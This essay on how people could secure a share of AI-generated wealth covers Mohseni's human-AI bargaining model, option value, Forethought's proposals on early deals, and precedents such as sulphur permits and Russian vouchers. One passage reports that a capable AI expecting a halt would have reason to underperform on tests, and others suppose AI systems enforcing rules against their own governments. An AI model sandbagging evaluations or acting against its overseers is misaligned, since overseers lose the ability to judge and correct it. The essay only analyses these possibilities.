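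People don't need all the resources to match their old standard of living, because AI makes each unit more productive. In Mohseni's main illustration, a third is enough. The AI must also leave people enough to keep human labour and institutions working, which takes 5 per cent in the illustration. Exchange can make both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where x̄ is the share that keeps people working and x_h is the share that makes them as well off as before. Here the limit is two thirds. How capable the AI is doesn't enter the condition, since a more capable AI gains proportionally more from cooperating but also produces proportionally more without people. An AI could be brilliant and still need people, for example if it had no robots to build its chips.

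People also have leverage from the damage they can do if talks fail, which Mohseni measures as a fraction, γ, of the AI's full output. The sum of γ and the AI's dependence on people, 1 − θ, must exceed the share people need, so x_h < 1 − θ + γ. Suppose θ has reached 0.9 and people could still destroy 30 per cent of the AI's output. Their combined leverage is 0.4, above the required third. If the AI then becomes ten times as capable and people can do only the same absolute amount of damage, γ falls to 0.03 and their combined leverage to 0.13.

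Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a tougher bargainer can still keep most of the gains. In Mohseni's illustration, people become worse off than before AI once θ reaches about 0.34, well below two thirds. In a wider sweep of the model's settings, the condition held in 62 per cent of cases, but people came out ahead through exchange alone in 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, and he doesn't present them as probabilities.

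### Why people might stop a good thing

In Mohseni's model, people and AI agree on terms in a first period, while AI still depends on people. If people expect the move to more independent AI to leave them worse off, they can halt it, which preserves those terms. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again in a second period, with the AI in a stronger position.

Halting a transition can waste a large gain. In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI that gives people's welfare a weight of 0.8 and its own goal a weight of 0.2 lets people have all the resources in the first period. In the second period, resources are so much more productive that 30 per cent would keep people just as well off, and the AI could use the other 70 per cent for its own goal. But the AI can't promise people the 30 per cent, and in 86 per cent of the second-period situations Mohseni tried, they stop a transition that could have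 benefited everyone.

If the AI doesn't care about people, the figure is 65 per cent. A fairly kind AI does worse because its generosity in the first period gives people more to lose. In this example, the wasteful halts disappear only if the AI's weight on human welfare is above about 0.995 or the AI can commit in advance to a share. For the same reason, a country that expects its rival to become too strong to be held to any treaty may prefer to fight now.

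To halt at the right time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. If everyone knows that people will stop any highly capable AI, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it means well. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt only on capability.

Mohseni assumes, without proof, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, and that people's power to damage it will shrink relative to its output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how new tasks for people can keep appearing, and if that continues, AI may never become fully independent. The two-period result also treats humanity as a single party that can halt AI. In practice, a government that wants a halt might find that a rival country would carry on, and companies that expect to gain from the transition may resist.

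Before Mohseni's paper appeared, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited and it would specialise in what it does best. Mohseni replies to such critics that this shows only that people would contribute something. Their contribution must also be worth more than the share they live on, and they must not undercut one another. If AI companies competed for human help, people could collect the full value of their contribution, but that value could be small.

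Others think a much richer world will easily support people. Mohseni accepts that growth makes this easier, but an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing from supporting them. If resources became more useful to people as fast as AI grew more capable, even an AI that cared only moderately about people might support them adequately. Nobody knows whether that will happen, since people will still need land and energy.

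The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law that all parties accept, with people living off what they own. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage, so their protection would depend entirely on whether the enforcer cared about them. That reply is weaker if the owners of AI still need courts to settle disputes among themselves, because they might then put up with a legal system that also protects everyone else, as rich people often do now.

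### Ownership, hostages and shared claims

Hold-up theory suggests that people should own part of what they help to build, so that the other side can't just stop paying them. A public stake in AI companies would bring dividends, and a large enough one would bring votes. But ownership works between private firms because a court will protect the owner. Kennecott still owned 49 per cent of its mine when Chile took it, so ownership protects people better against companies than against a state.

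The state can get a stake in AI companies more easily early on, while they still want permits, electricity or public money. It could also buy one later, for as long as it can raise the money. Grossman and Hart's warning about incentives applies in both cases, because investors build less if they must hand over a large share first or expect the state to take one later.

Williamson proposed a second remedy, which he called hostages. The side that might break its word hands over something it would lose by doing so. An AI company could place some of its assets with an independent trustee, who would pass them to the public if the company stopped paying. It would have to do this early, because once it needed nothing from the public, it would have no reason to agree. The hostage also has to grow with the company, so company shares would work better than cash. A deposit of $100 billion might restrain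 a firm that saves $20 billion a year by breaking its promise, but not one that saves $2 trillion a year.

Kennecott spread its claims among parties who would still have power later. A government could do the same by selling part of the public's claim on AI profits to foreign pension funds, electricity companies and chipmakers, on terms that require the AI company to pay every holder or none. If the company stopped paying citizens, it would also default on suppliers it still needed. Unlike a right to strike, this could still protect people after their work had lost its value.

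The partners have to be ones the AI company can't satisfy separately. Chile could keep selling copper to Kennecott's customers, and an AI company would likewise try to pay the chipmakers and drop the citizens. People would also depend on partners with interests of their own. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controlling something the AI needs stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them at a much lower θ. Much of the difference comes from assuming that the small group bargains better and has less to lose from conflict. But in the model, the group has no reason to share what it gets, so it would have to hold the same claim as everyone else, and somebody would have to arrange that before the group realised it could do better alone.

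People could also avoid committing everything at once. Kennecott put no new money into its expansion, and a government could similarly limit its commitment by granting data centre permits for five years at a time or licensing public records to AI companies for a limited period. Much would depend on what happened when a licence ran out and the parties disagreed about renewing it. This approach doesn't require a full settlement now, but it protects people only while the companies still need the next permit or licence.

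## When is waiting worth more than signing now?

A government that limits permits to five years can change the terms once it has seen how the industry develops. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. They worked out the theory to decide when to build a factory or develop wild land, but it also helps show when people should wait for a better-informed agreement about AI wealth.

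### What a later choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to build on wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea in its simplest form. A planner can build now or leave the land wild. One period later, the planner learns how much the buildings and the wild land are worth, and can choose again only if the land is still wild.

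Suppose the buildings will be worth 70 in the later period, and the wild land will be worth either 100 or 20, with equal odds. The wild land is worth 60 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds at once. A planner who waits keeps the land wild if it turns out to be worth 100 and builds if it turns out to be worth 20, for an average of 85. The extra 15 over building at once is the option value. Building early makes sense only if the buildings are worth at least 15 more than the wild land in the earlier period.

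In Fisher's notation,

option value = E[max(W, B)] − max(E[W], E[B]),

where W and B are the later values of the wild and the built land, and E is the average over possible futures. The result can't be negative, because a planner who waits can always do what the averages recommended. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, looked only at the averages.

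Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that their formula is equivalent. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, the factory's sales are worth 1,100 today on average, so building now brings an average profit of 100. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an even chance of making 650, which is worth about 295 today, so it should wait even though building now looks profitable.

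According to the OECD, waiting has this value only when the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the planner did. But a government can't learn everything it would want to know about sharing wealth just by waiting. For example, nobody learns how people live on a guaranteed income by watching a country that doesn't pay one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies decide when to adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, which costs money but teaches the company something before it commits.

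*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that delaying a decision counts as holding an option only if the person delaying has a credible right to act later and can limit the losses in the meantime. The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model is certain to be able to build next year, but people who put off a claim on AI wealth can't be as sure that they will be able to press it later.

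### When waiting does lasting damage

Climate economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because both acting and waiting can have permanent effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power stations required to install equipment that cleans their smoke. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the money can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and can do permanent damage to forests and lakes, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

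In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, a society can pay once to end its emissions for good, while the harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should pay as soon as the expected harm avoided equals the cost. Pindyck multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If the interest rate is 4 per cent, the harm has no trend, and its yearly volatility is 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the society should wait until the expected harm avoided is double the cost. Longer-lasting pollution does more harm over the years, so the society should act sooner, but it still has a reason to wait.

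Results from other models are less clear. In Kolstad (1996), *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, a society still learning about the damage from emissions may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less now on equipment that may prove unnecessary. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning is a reason to emit less now if cutting emissions involves no irrecoverable costs. If some of the cost is irrecoverable, uncertainty can push the decision either way. In Fisher and Narain's (2003) numerical model, the risk of wasted equipment outweighed the permanence of the gases.

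That ranking applies to greenhouse gases but not to AI wealth. A rule that is very hard to amend is like the cleaning equipment, because people can't recover their losses from a bad one. Lost leverage is like the gas in the air. People would have a good reason to wait if they could easily regain their leverage, for example by retraining for jobs that machines can't do. If they lost it for good, waiting would also commit them to something they couldn't undo.

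The theory also assumes that people will learn what they need to know by waiting. In 1998, Pindyck saw little evidence that uncertainty about the social costs of global warming was being resolved, even though the estimates kept changing. A parliament that waits until it understands the AI economy could also find that estimates keep changing while the uncertainty remains.

### What people would learn by waiting

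Nobody knows how large the economy will be. A payment of 1,500 a month might be more than a slowly growing country can afford but trivial in one where output doubles every year.

It is also unclear what will stay scarce. If robots make food, clothes and medicine almost free but can't make more land near the sea or the city centre, people will need protection from rising rents more than cash for groceries. If energy is what stays scarce, they might want a claim on electricity.

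The profits could also go to people whom the tax doesn't cover, as with the earlier levy on AI companies.

The hardest thing to foresee is what people will value. Forethought gives the example of someone who sells their claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting much more than they have, and later thinks of many things they could have done with it. People who no longer need to work might also care more about having a say in how their town or country is run than about a larger income.

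Company accounts and land prices could show within a few years where AI profits are going, while people may take decades to find out what they want from a life without paid work. This is a reason to let parliament revise the tax base soon and to leave the final division of the wealth open for longer.

### The case against early lock-in

Some philosophers think humanity should avoid fixing its future for much longer than that. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that people have been designing perfect societies since Plato's *Republic* and that many of those designs now look dystopian. He sees no reason to expect today's designs to age better. He would aim instead for a society that is safe and rich, can settle disputes peacefully, and still has many futures open to it. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education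 will help.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have called one version of this the long reflection. According to a review of Ord's book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord wants humanity first to escape the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, and then to work out what kind of future would be best. He doesn't think people would need complete certainty, or complete agreement about ethics, before acting.

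AI could make rules last longer, so mistakes in them would matter more than they do now. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could train an AI system with the goal of enforcing a particular constitution, and give it control of the police and the army. The government would store copies of the system in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same goal. Constitutions now change partly because judges die and new ones read them differently, but this one could stay the same for as long as the system ran.

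In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that even a minimal set of shared norms could grow into a much more complete lock-in. He compares this to a world government that has secured its power for ten years and uses that time to secure it for another twenty, and then forty. This is a reason to have doubts about a guaranteed minimum income. If a country lets the agency that makes the payments decide who counts as a resident, the agency's rules could become the basis for voting rights or housing, although parliament only meant to guarantee an income.

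In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to hold back change while humanity reflects could lock in its own values. He thinks MacAskill worries about the wrong danger, because long life alone wouldn't lock in an AI system's values. Firms, cities and nations can live almost forever and still change theirs. Hanson also doubts that debate among experts has ever changed values much. MacAskill accepts part of this. He says people must lock in some institutions to stop other people from locking in everything, and calls this the lock-in paradox.

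The paradox weakens the case against early guarantees. MacAskill and Ord are mainly concerned with choices such as which values should guide civilisation and who should own the resources of space. A right to vote, or an income high enough to live on, doesn't settle those questions. Because people without money or influence would have no part in a long reflection, someone who wants one has a reason to protect these claims early, but should be much more reluctant to sign a permanent division of all future wealth.

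### An illustration with numbers

Waiting lets the public learn more but reduces its leverage, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one in which the profits from AI go to the companies that sell it and one in which they go to the owners of land and energy. If parliament fixes a tax on AI companies today, the tax is worth 100 to the public in the first future and 20 in the second, or 60 on average.

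A rule chosen later could fit what had happened by then. If people had kept all their leverage, it would be worth 100, compared with 60 for a rule signed today, so the option value of waiting is 40. But if only a fraction r of their leverage survives, they will get 100r by waiting, so signing today is better if r is below 0.6.

Parliament could also secure a floor now (a guaranteed minimum) worth 30 in either future, and leave the remaining 70 for later talks. People would then get 30 + 70r. If r is below 1, this beats waiting, because 30 of the 100 no longer depends on leverage. It beats fixing the whole rule today if r is above about 0.43.

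| Leverage that survives (r) | Fix the whole rule today | Wait | Sign a floor, bargain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 90 | 93 |

In the averages, a fall from 100 to 80 counts the same as a fall from 40 to 20, although the second would hurt most people far more. Economists often correct for this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income is worth the same. On that scale, an even chance of 100 or 20 is only as good as a guaranteed 45. Signing the whole rule now then beats waiting only if r is below about 0.45, and the floor beats the whole rule if r is above about 0.21.

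People who dislike risk are less keen to sign early in the example because it treats r as known, so the rule fixed today is the only gamble. If r were instead equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, waiting would yield 20 or 100, which is exactly as risky as signing the whole rule and also worth 45. The floor would yield 44 or 100, which is worth about 66.

The floor does well partly because it is free in the example. In practice, the owners of AI would probably want something in return, such as a promise of lower taxes. If that costs the public 6, the floor is best only when r is between about 0.51 and 0.8. If it costs more than 12, the floor is never best.

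Signing a floor might also weaken people's position in the later talks. People with a guaranteed income may be less willing to strike for more, and the owners can tell voters that they have already paid. If the floor reduces what people win in the later talks by a fifth, their total is 30 + 56r, and the floor is the best choice only for r between about 0.54 and 0.68. If it reduces their later winnings by more than about 29 per cent, they should either sign everything or wait. A floor could also strengthen their position, because strikers who can feed their families can hold out longer. The example can't show which effect is stronger, and the best choice depends heavily on that.

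This comparison assumes that signed promises hold, but Chile's copper contracts did not. Suppose that a promise survives with probability h and is worth nothing otherwise. The floor then beats waiting only if h is greater than r, so signing early makes sense only if people expect the law, or whatever else protects the agreement, to outlast their leverage. If leverage has a 50 per cent chance of surviving in full and the promise has a 40 per cent chance, waiting gives 50 on average and the floor gives 47.

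The example may also overstate the value of waiting, because it assumes the later rule fits perfectly. If people still understood the economy poorly when talks resumed, and the best rule they could write was worth 80, signing the whole rule today would be the best choice for any r below 0.75.

Governments can also influence r. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests slowing AI development, for example by keeping human decisions essential to AI research, or by international rules that require people to supervise robots. Such rules would let people learn more before they lost their leverage. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes that the leading country start with a one-month pause, which its leaders could extend if needed. One commenter replied that opponents would see even a short pause as the first step towards a very long one. A pause would also put a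 country at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on, and MacAskill calls the competition between the United States and China a prisoner's dilemma.

### Deals that depend on not knowing

In the illustration, learning more helps people choose a better rule. But information can also remove the reason for a deal. For example, nobody will insure a house against lightning after lightning has struck it. The owner and the insurer can both gain from the contract while both are uncertain. Forethought argues that, for this reason, people would have to make some agreements about AI wealth early or not at all.

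Its main case is again the agreement between the United States and China, where each country values an even chance of getting either 10,000 units or 1 as much as a guaranteed 100. Together they need only 200 to be as well off as without a deal, which leaves a gain, or surplus, of 9,800 for them to divide.

The surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win.

| Chance that the stronger country wins | Surplus from a deal | Share of all resources |
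|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

Both countries would accept an even split as long as the stronger one's chance of winning is below about 92 per cent. If that chance is 99 per cent, a deal is still possible, but the stronger country would demand at least 91 per cent of the resources, and the weaker would accept as little as 0.01 per cent.

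Forethought argues that the country that is behind should not wait in the hope of better news. If both countries judge the evidence sensibly, neither can expect its chances to improve on average, because it would already have raised its estimate. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance, which makes the surplus from a deal about 8,400. Next year's news will move that chance to either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal odds. The surplus would then be about 9,350 or 6,020, an average of about 7,690, because it falls more at 90 per cent than it rises at 70. The country that is ahead might still hold out for the stronger position it expects to have later, so the weaker country would have to offer it a larger share to sign now.

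The gain from a deal depends heavily on Forethought's assumption that the countries care about orders of magnitude. A government that valued every unit equally would think the gamble worth 5,000 units, so an even split would offer it no gain. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each country believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, which is more than half.

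The argument works less well between the public and the owners of AI, because they aren't equally uncertain. An office clerk knows that she is unlikely ever to own an AI company, and the owners know it too. Rival companies are more like the two countries. Several might hope to dominate the market without knowing which will, so each could gain by agreeing that the winner will share its profits with the others. The public would get a share only if somebody wrote it into the contract while the companies were still uncertain. A country with no AI industry has little to offer in such a deal, since under Forethought's formula a party with a 1 per cent chance of winning would settle for just over one unit.

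Forethought also describes deals about how large the total will be. In its example, Annie and Bob will each have 100 if the total is large and 10 if it is small, with equal odds. Annie doesn't mind risk, while Bob cares about proportional changes and values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the total is large and she will pay him 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18, which he values the same as a guaranteed 35.5. A public that gave up part of its gains in a boom for protection in a slump would be in Bob's position. It would have to check that the other side could pay, since Annie is left with only 2 in the bad case.

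The remaining kind of deal concerns moral questions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that further thought will show that a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Ava believes that each unit of resources would then do a hundred times as much good as it otherwise would. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units in both cases. Ben promises Ava all his units if the view proves right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. His average rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do almost doubles. They might ask an AI system they both trust to judge whether the view is right. Such deals could direct resources to people who care about using them well, but they do little for people who need an income.

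### Would anyone keep these deals?

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, and whichever country pulled ahead would gain enormously by breaking it. Forethought suggests that they grow at the same pace and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms treaties, so that neither could win by cheating once. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish a breach even if their own government objected, or build a joint force to police the agreement. Forethought is unsure whether this would work but is more hopeful than not. It admits that one side might build a decisive weapon in secret and that leaders might not trust untested methods.

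A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements throughout history. Replying to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader argued that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely.

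Courts can enforce private deals, but they may refuse to enforce the ones that matter most. Two people who expect governments to auction future resources can place money with a trustee today, and the winner can use it to bid. Such auctions are plausible, since people treated the idea of auctioning radio frequencies as a joke before the first American sale raised more than $600 million. If governments gave every citizen an equal claim instead, people would receive most of their wealth after the deal, and in most countries with English-style common law people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If people couldn't sell their claims at all, they would have only political influence to trade.

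These limits block some useful insurance, but they also protect people from the unwise early commitments that worry Forethought most. Those who understand early what future claims are worth will probably be rich and well connected. Forethought mentions how cheaply many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s.

### Guardrails on early deals

Forethought would limit a deal to people who can show that they understand it. Ideally, the test would measure judgement as well as knowledge. People already disagree about how much understanding someone needs before consenting to euthanasia or some kinds of surgery, and they would probably disagree about how much these deals require too.

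Another safeguard is to let a later judge void a deal. Courts can already release someone who signed under duress or by mistake, or whose contract is grossly unfair, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought would allow broader grounds, perhaps with help from AI advisers who understood the choices better. The judge would need to distinguish deals that were foolish given what people knew when they signed from deals that merely turned out badly. If the judge could cancel any deal that someone regretted, nobody would sell insurance, because the losing side would always ask to be released. If this safeguard were optional, the people most likely to make a terrible deal might leave it out, so Forethought suggests making it compulsory for some or all deals.

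Forethought thinks that a cap on how much people can commit may be more robust, because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. Its suggested limit of 10 per cent would leave each person with at least 90 per cent of their claim, however foolish the deal. A government could likewise permanently commit only a small part of the public's share of AI wealth. But a cap only limits what people can lose through the deals they sign, and doesn't protect the rest of their claim if nobody has promised to honour it.

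Forethought concludes that allowing some early deals with safeguards would be much better than allowing none, and it leans towards starting with the safest and most promising. It prefers deals that stake wealth people already have over deals that commit large parts of their future income or political influence. It accepts that strict tests and caps would keep many people out of deals that would have been good for them.

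## Do rules written early favour those already on top?

Tests and caps can stop people from signing foolish deals, but they don't help if the rule itself gives the best claims to whoever is powerful when parliament writes it. Governments have created valuable new rights several times in the past century, including rights to pollute the air, to broadcast on a radio frequency and to own part of a state factory. In most cases the early owners did well, though some later lost their gains.

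### Free permits for existing power stations

In 1990 the United States Congress limited how much sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, power stations could emit. It created tradable permits called allowances, each covering one ton, so that a company able to cut its emissions cheaply could sell spare allowances to one that couldn't. Existing power stations got nearly all the allowances free, based on how much fuel they had burned in the past. Economists call this grandfathering, and several countries have shared out fishing quotas in the same way.

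Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, a plant that closed after the law passed kept its allowances, while a company that built a new plant generally had to buy them from somebody else. Another section sets the formula for the allowances that large, dirty plants get from 2000 onwards. It multiplies the energy in the fuel a plant burned in a typical year between 1985 and 1987 by a fixed emission rate of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units. A plant that had used 50 trillion British thermal units a year, roughly as much as a big coal station, would get about 30,000 allowances every year.

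Congress also made special deals. For example, it gave most of the dirtiest plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio a combined 200,000 extra allowances a year from 1995 to 1999. Joskow and Schmalensee, two economists who studied the allocation, compared the process to the way legislators divide up government spending.

The government could have auctioned the allowances and used the money to cut taxes. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power companies and their customers' representatives would have fought an auction, and that free allowances gave politicians something to hand out in return for support. It was also reasonable to expect that free allowances wouldn't make the companies' owners rich. Regulators at the time based electricity prices on the cost of supplying power, so a company couldn't charge customers for allowances it got free.

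### What European power companies earned

The European Union started a similar market for carbon dioxide in 2005. It issued more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, almost all of them free, and about 60 per cent went to the power sector. But many European power companies set their own prices.

A free allowance still costs something to use, because the company could have sold it. A typical coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. If allowances trade at €20, the plant uses €17 worth of them for each megawatt-hour. Unless the price of electricity also covers that €17, the plant earns more by selling the allowances than by generating. The price of electricity therefore rises, just as it would if the company had bought the allowances, and the company keeps the extra revenue.

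Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, estimated that German and Dutch wholesale power prices rose by 60 to 100 per cent of the cost of the allowances. In their model of the Belgian, French, German and Dutch power markets, with allowances at €20, free allocation alone added €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion a year to profits. In the scenario with full competition and no fall in demand, total profits nearly doubled, from €13.9 billion to €27.5 billion. Companies would have made €5.9 billion of that increase even if they had paid for every allowance, because nuclear plants emit no carbon dioxide and could sell at the new, higher price.

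Sijm and colleagues treat these sums as order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because their model leaves out new power stations that might lower prices. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the 2005 windfall of the four largest Dutch power companies at only €19 million, assuming they had sold most of that year's electricity in advance, when carbon was cheaper. Sijm and colleagues estimate the Dutch power sector's windfall in an average year at €300 million to €600 million.

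Their most useful figure on what incumbents need comes from a study for the British government. British power companies received free allowances for 134 million tonnes a year, about three times the 45 million they would have needed to break even in the study's model. Higher electricity prices would have covered the rest of their costs.

The EU has since moved towards auctions. From 2013 it made power companies in most member states buy their allowances, while steel, cement and chemical firms still received many of theirs free. In *Q&A*, a guide to the reform from the climate news site Carbon Brief, Dwyer (2026) reports that companies now buy about 57 per cent of all allowances at auction, which raised around €43 billion in 2025. The official reason for the remaining free allowances is that factories might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Power companies can't easily threaten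 to move. AI companies may be more like steelmakers, since they can serve customers in one country from data centres in another.

### Why economists often don't mind who gets the permits

Under some conditions, who first owns tradable rights does not affect how efficiently people use them. Ronald Coase suggested a general version of this idea in 1960, and David Montgomery proved it for pollution permits in 1972. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call it the independence property.

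Suppose two factories, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes, and the government issues permits for only 100 tonnes in total. A can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne, while B would have to spend €50. The cheapest way to meet the limit is for A to stop emitting, at a total cost of €1,000, and B to carry on. If permits trade at €30, this happens whichever factory holds them first.

| Who starts with the permits | A gains or loses | B gains or loses | The treasury gains | Total cost |
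|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +€2,000 | −€3,000 | 0 | €1,000 |
| B | −€1,000 | 0 | 0 | €1,000 |
| The government, which auctions them | −€1,000 | −€3,000 | +€3,000 | €1,000 |

In all three rows the air is equally clean and the clean-up costs the same, but €3,000 ends up in a different place. Hahn and Stavins point out that this lets a legislature use the permits to win over powerful interests without making the policy dirtier or more expensive. Free permits buy off the companies most able to block the law. These companies know exactly what a new rule will cost them and can lobby against it, whereas the public's gain is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to write to their representative.

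Hahn and Stavins list several reasons the property can fail, including high trading costs, free permits that depend on what a company does later, and companies large enough to influence the price. They found support for the property in some real markets but not in others. AI has few leading firms, and one that held most of the licences to use some scarce input might refuse to sell any to a rival. The table also leaves out an advantage of auctions, which is that a government that raises €3,000 this way can use it to cut taxes that discourage people from working or investing.

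The property is much less reassuring when an agreement is meant to decide who gets the money. The sulphur law was meant to clean the air, and it could do that while making some companies richer. An agreement on AI wealth that leaves most of the wealth with its present owners has mostly failed, even if they use it efficiently.

### Television channels

American broadcasters also got their frequency licences free, and when the owner of a station sold it, much of the price could reflect the value of the licence. In 1959 Coase proposed that the government sell the right to use frequencies to the highest bidder. The government did not try this until the 1990s. Forethought notes that the government's later auctions have raised tens of billions of dollars and that companies now routinely buy and sell the licences.

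Broadcasters escaped this change. Congress decided in 1996 that only existing stations could have the first digital television licences, and each received a second channel free. Stations had to return one of their two channels once viewers had switched to digital. The government aimed to finish by 2006, but the full-power stations didn't switch off their old signals until 2009.

By then mobile phone companies badly wanted more frequencies. In an auction held in 2016 and 2017, the government paid 175 stations about $10 billion to give up their channels or move to less useful ones, and sold the freed frequencies to phone companies and others for almost $20 billion. It paid broadcasters for something it had given them for free, but it still came out more than $7 billion ahead after expenses. The phone companies got frequencies that stations might otherwise have defended in court and in Congress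 for years.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried the opposite approach. In October 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Everyone started with the same voucher, but according to Forethought, most people sold theirs almost at once for tiny sums, because hyperinflation had left them struggling and they knew little about shares, and the wealth ended up with a small number of insiders.

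Cheap sales were only one reason. The equal distribution covered only part of the wealth, and insiders wrote the rules for much of the rest. Managers and workers could buy controlling stakes in their own companies on favourable terms, and managers could then buy out or pressure the workers. In 1995 the government handed large stakes in oil and metal companies to a few well-connected banks through a scheme called loans for shares.

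Some of those who sold may have had good reason to. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and a family that needs food this week may sensibly accept a tenth of what a share will be worth in ten years. The buyers were the people who could afford to wait. Free trading makes permit markets efficient, but it also moves claims from people without savings to people with them.

This affects the timing of any plan to give citizens shares in AI companies. If people receive the shares after wages have collapsed, many will have to sell them to pay the rent. Fewer will have to sell if they receive the shares while most people still have jobs, or alongside a guaranteed minimum income.

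### Who would be grandfathered in an AI agreement?

The leading AI companies are the obvious incumbents. Suppose governments limit the computing power companies can use to train AI models, for safety reasons, and hand out free licences according to how much each company used in 2026. The limit would make AI services scarcer and more expensive, and those companies would keep the extra money, as European power companies did. A newcomer would have to buy licences from the firms it was trying to compete with.

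The date of the baseline also matters. Congress passed the sulphur law in 1990 and used fuel records from 1985 to 1987, which companies could no longer change. Sijm and colleagues noted that European power companies had a reason to produce more if they expected their current emissions to count towards future free allowances. If a government announced in 2027 that it would divide licences by market share in 2035, it would be rewarding companies for racing ahead in the meantime.

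Present shareholders could gain less visibly, through exemptions. How much an exemption costs depends on whether it is a fixed amount or a percentage. Suppose AI companies together make 100 in profit today and will make 10,000 later. A tax that permanently exempts the first 100 of profit gives up 1 per cent of the later tax base. A rule that reserves 80 per cent of all future profits for today's owners gives them 8,000 of the later 10,000. When first made, either might look like a modest promise to protect existing investors.

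Countries could be incumbents as well. An international agreement that divided future resources by each country's computing capacity or national income would make today's lead permanent. Even the equal deal between the United States and China described earlier would leave out every country not strong enough to be invited.

Some ordinary people would also have an advantage over those who came later. If displaced workers received payments in proportion to their past wages, an accountant who lost her job at 50 would do well, but a graduate who never found a first job would get nothing. Similarly, under the sulphur law, a closed plant kept its allowances and a new plant had none. Unions would have an incentive to negotiate for such payments because their members have already had jobs.

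The analogy with past incumbents is imperfect. Few people in 1990 doubted that the big power companies would still exist ten years later, but today's leading AI companies could fall behind within a few years. If they do, giving them favourable terms now might do little harm, or it might keep them in the lead when they would otherwise have lost it. A power plant's past fuel use was also a rough guide to how much it would lose from the sulphur rules, while a company's share of computing power in 2026 gives little indication of what it would lose by sharing its future profits.

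### Is it worth paying them?

Buying off incumbents can be well worth the money. At the 2004 auction price of $273, the roughly 9 million allowances the government issued each year were worth about $2.4 billion. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of the programme's benefits ranging from $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 per cent of it from better health. If the law needed free allowances to pass, Americans got at least 24 times as much as they gave away. The law passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

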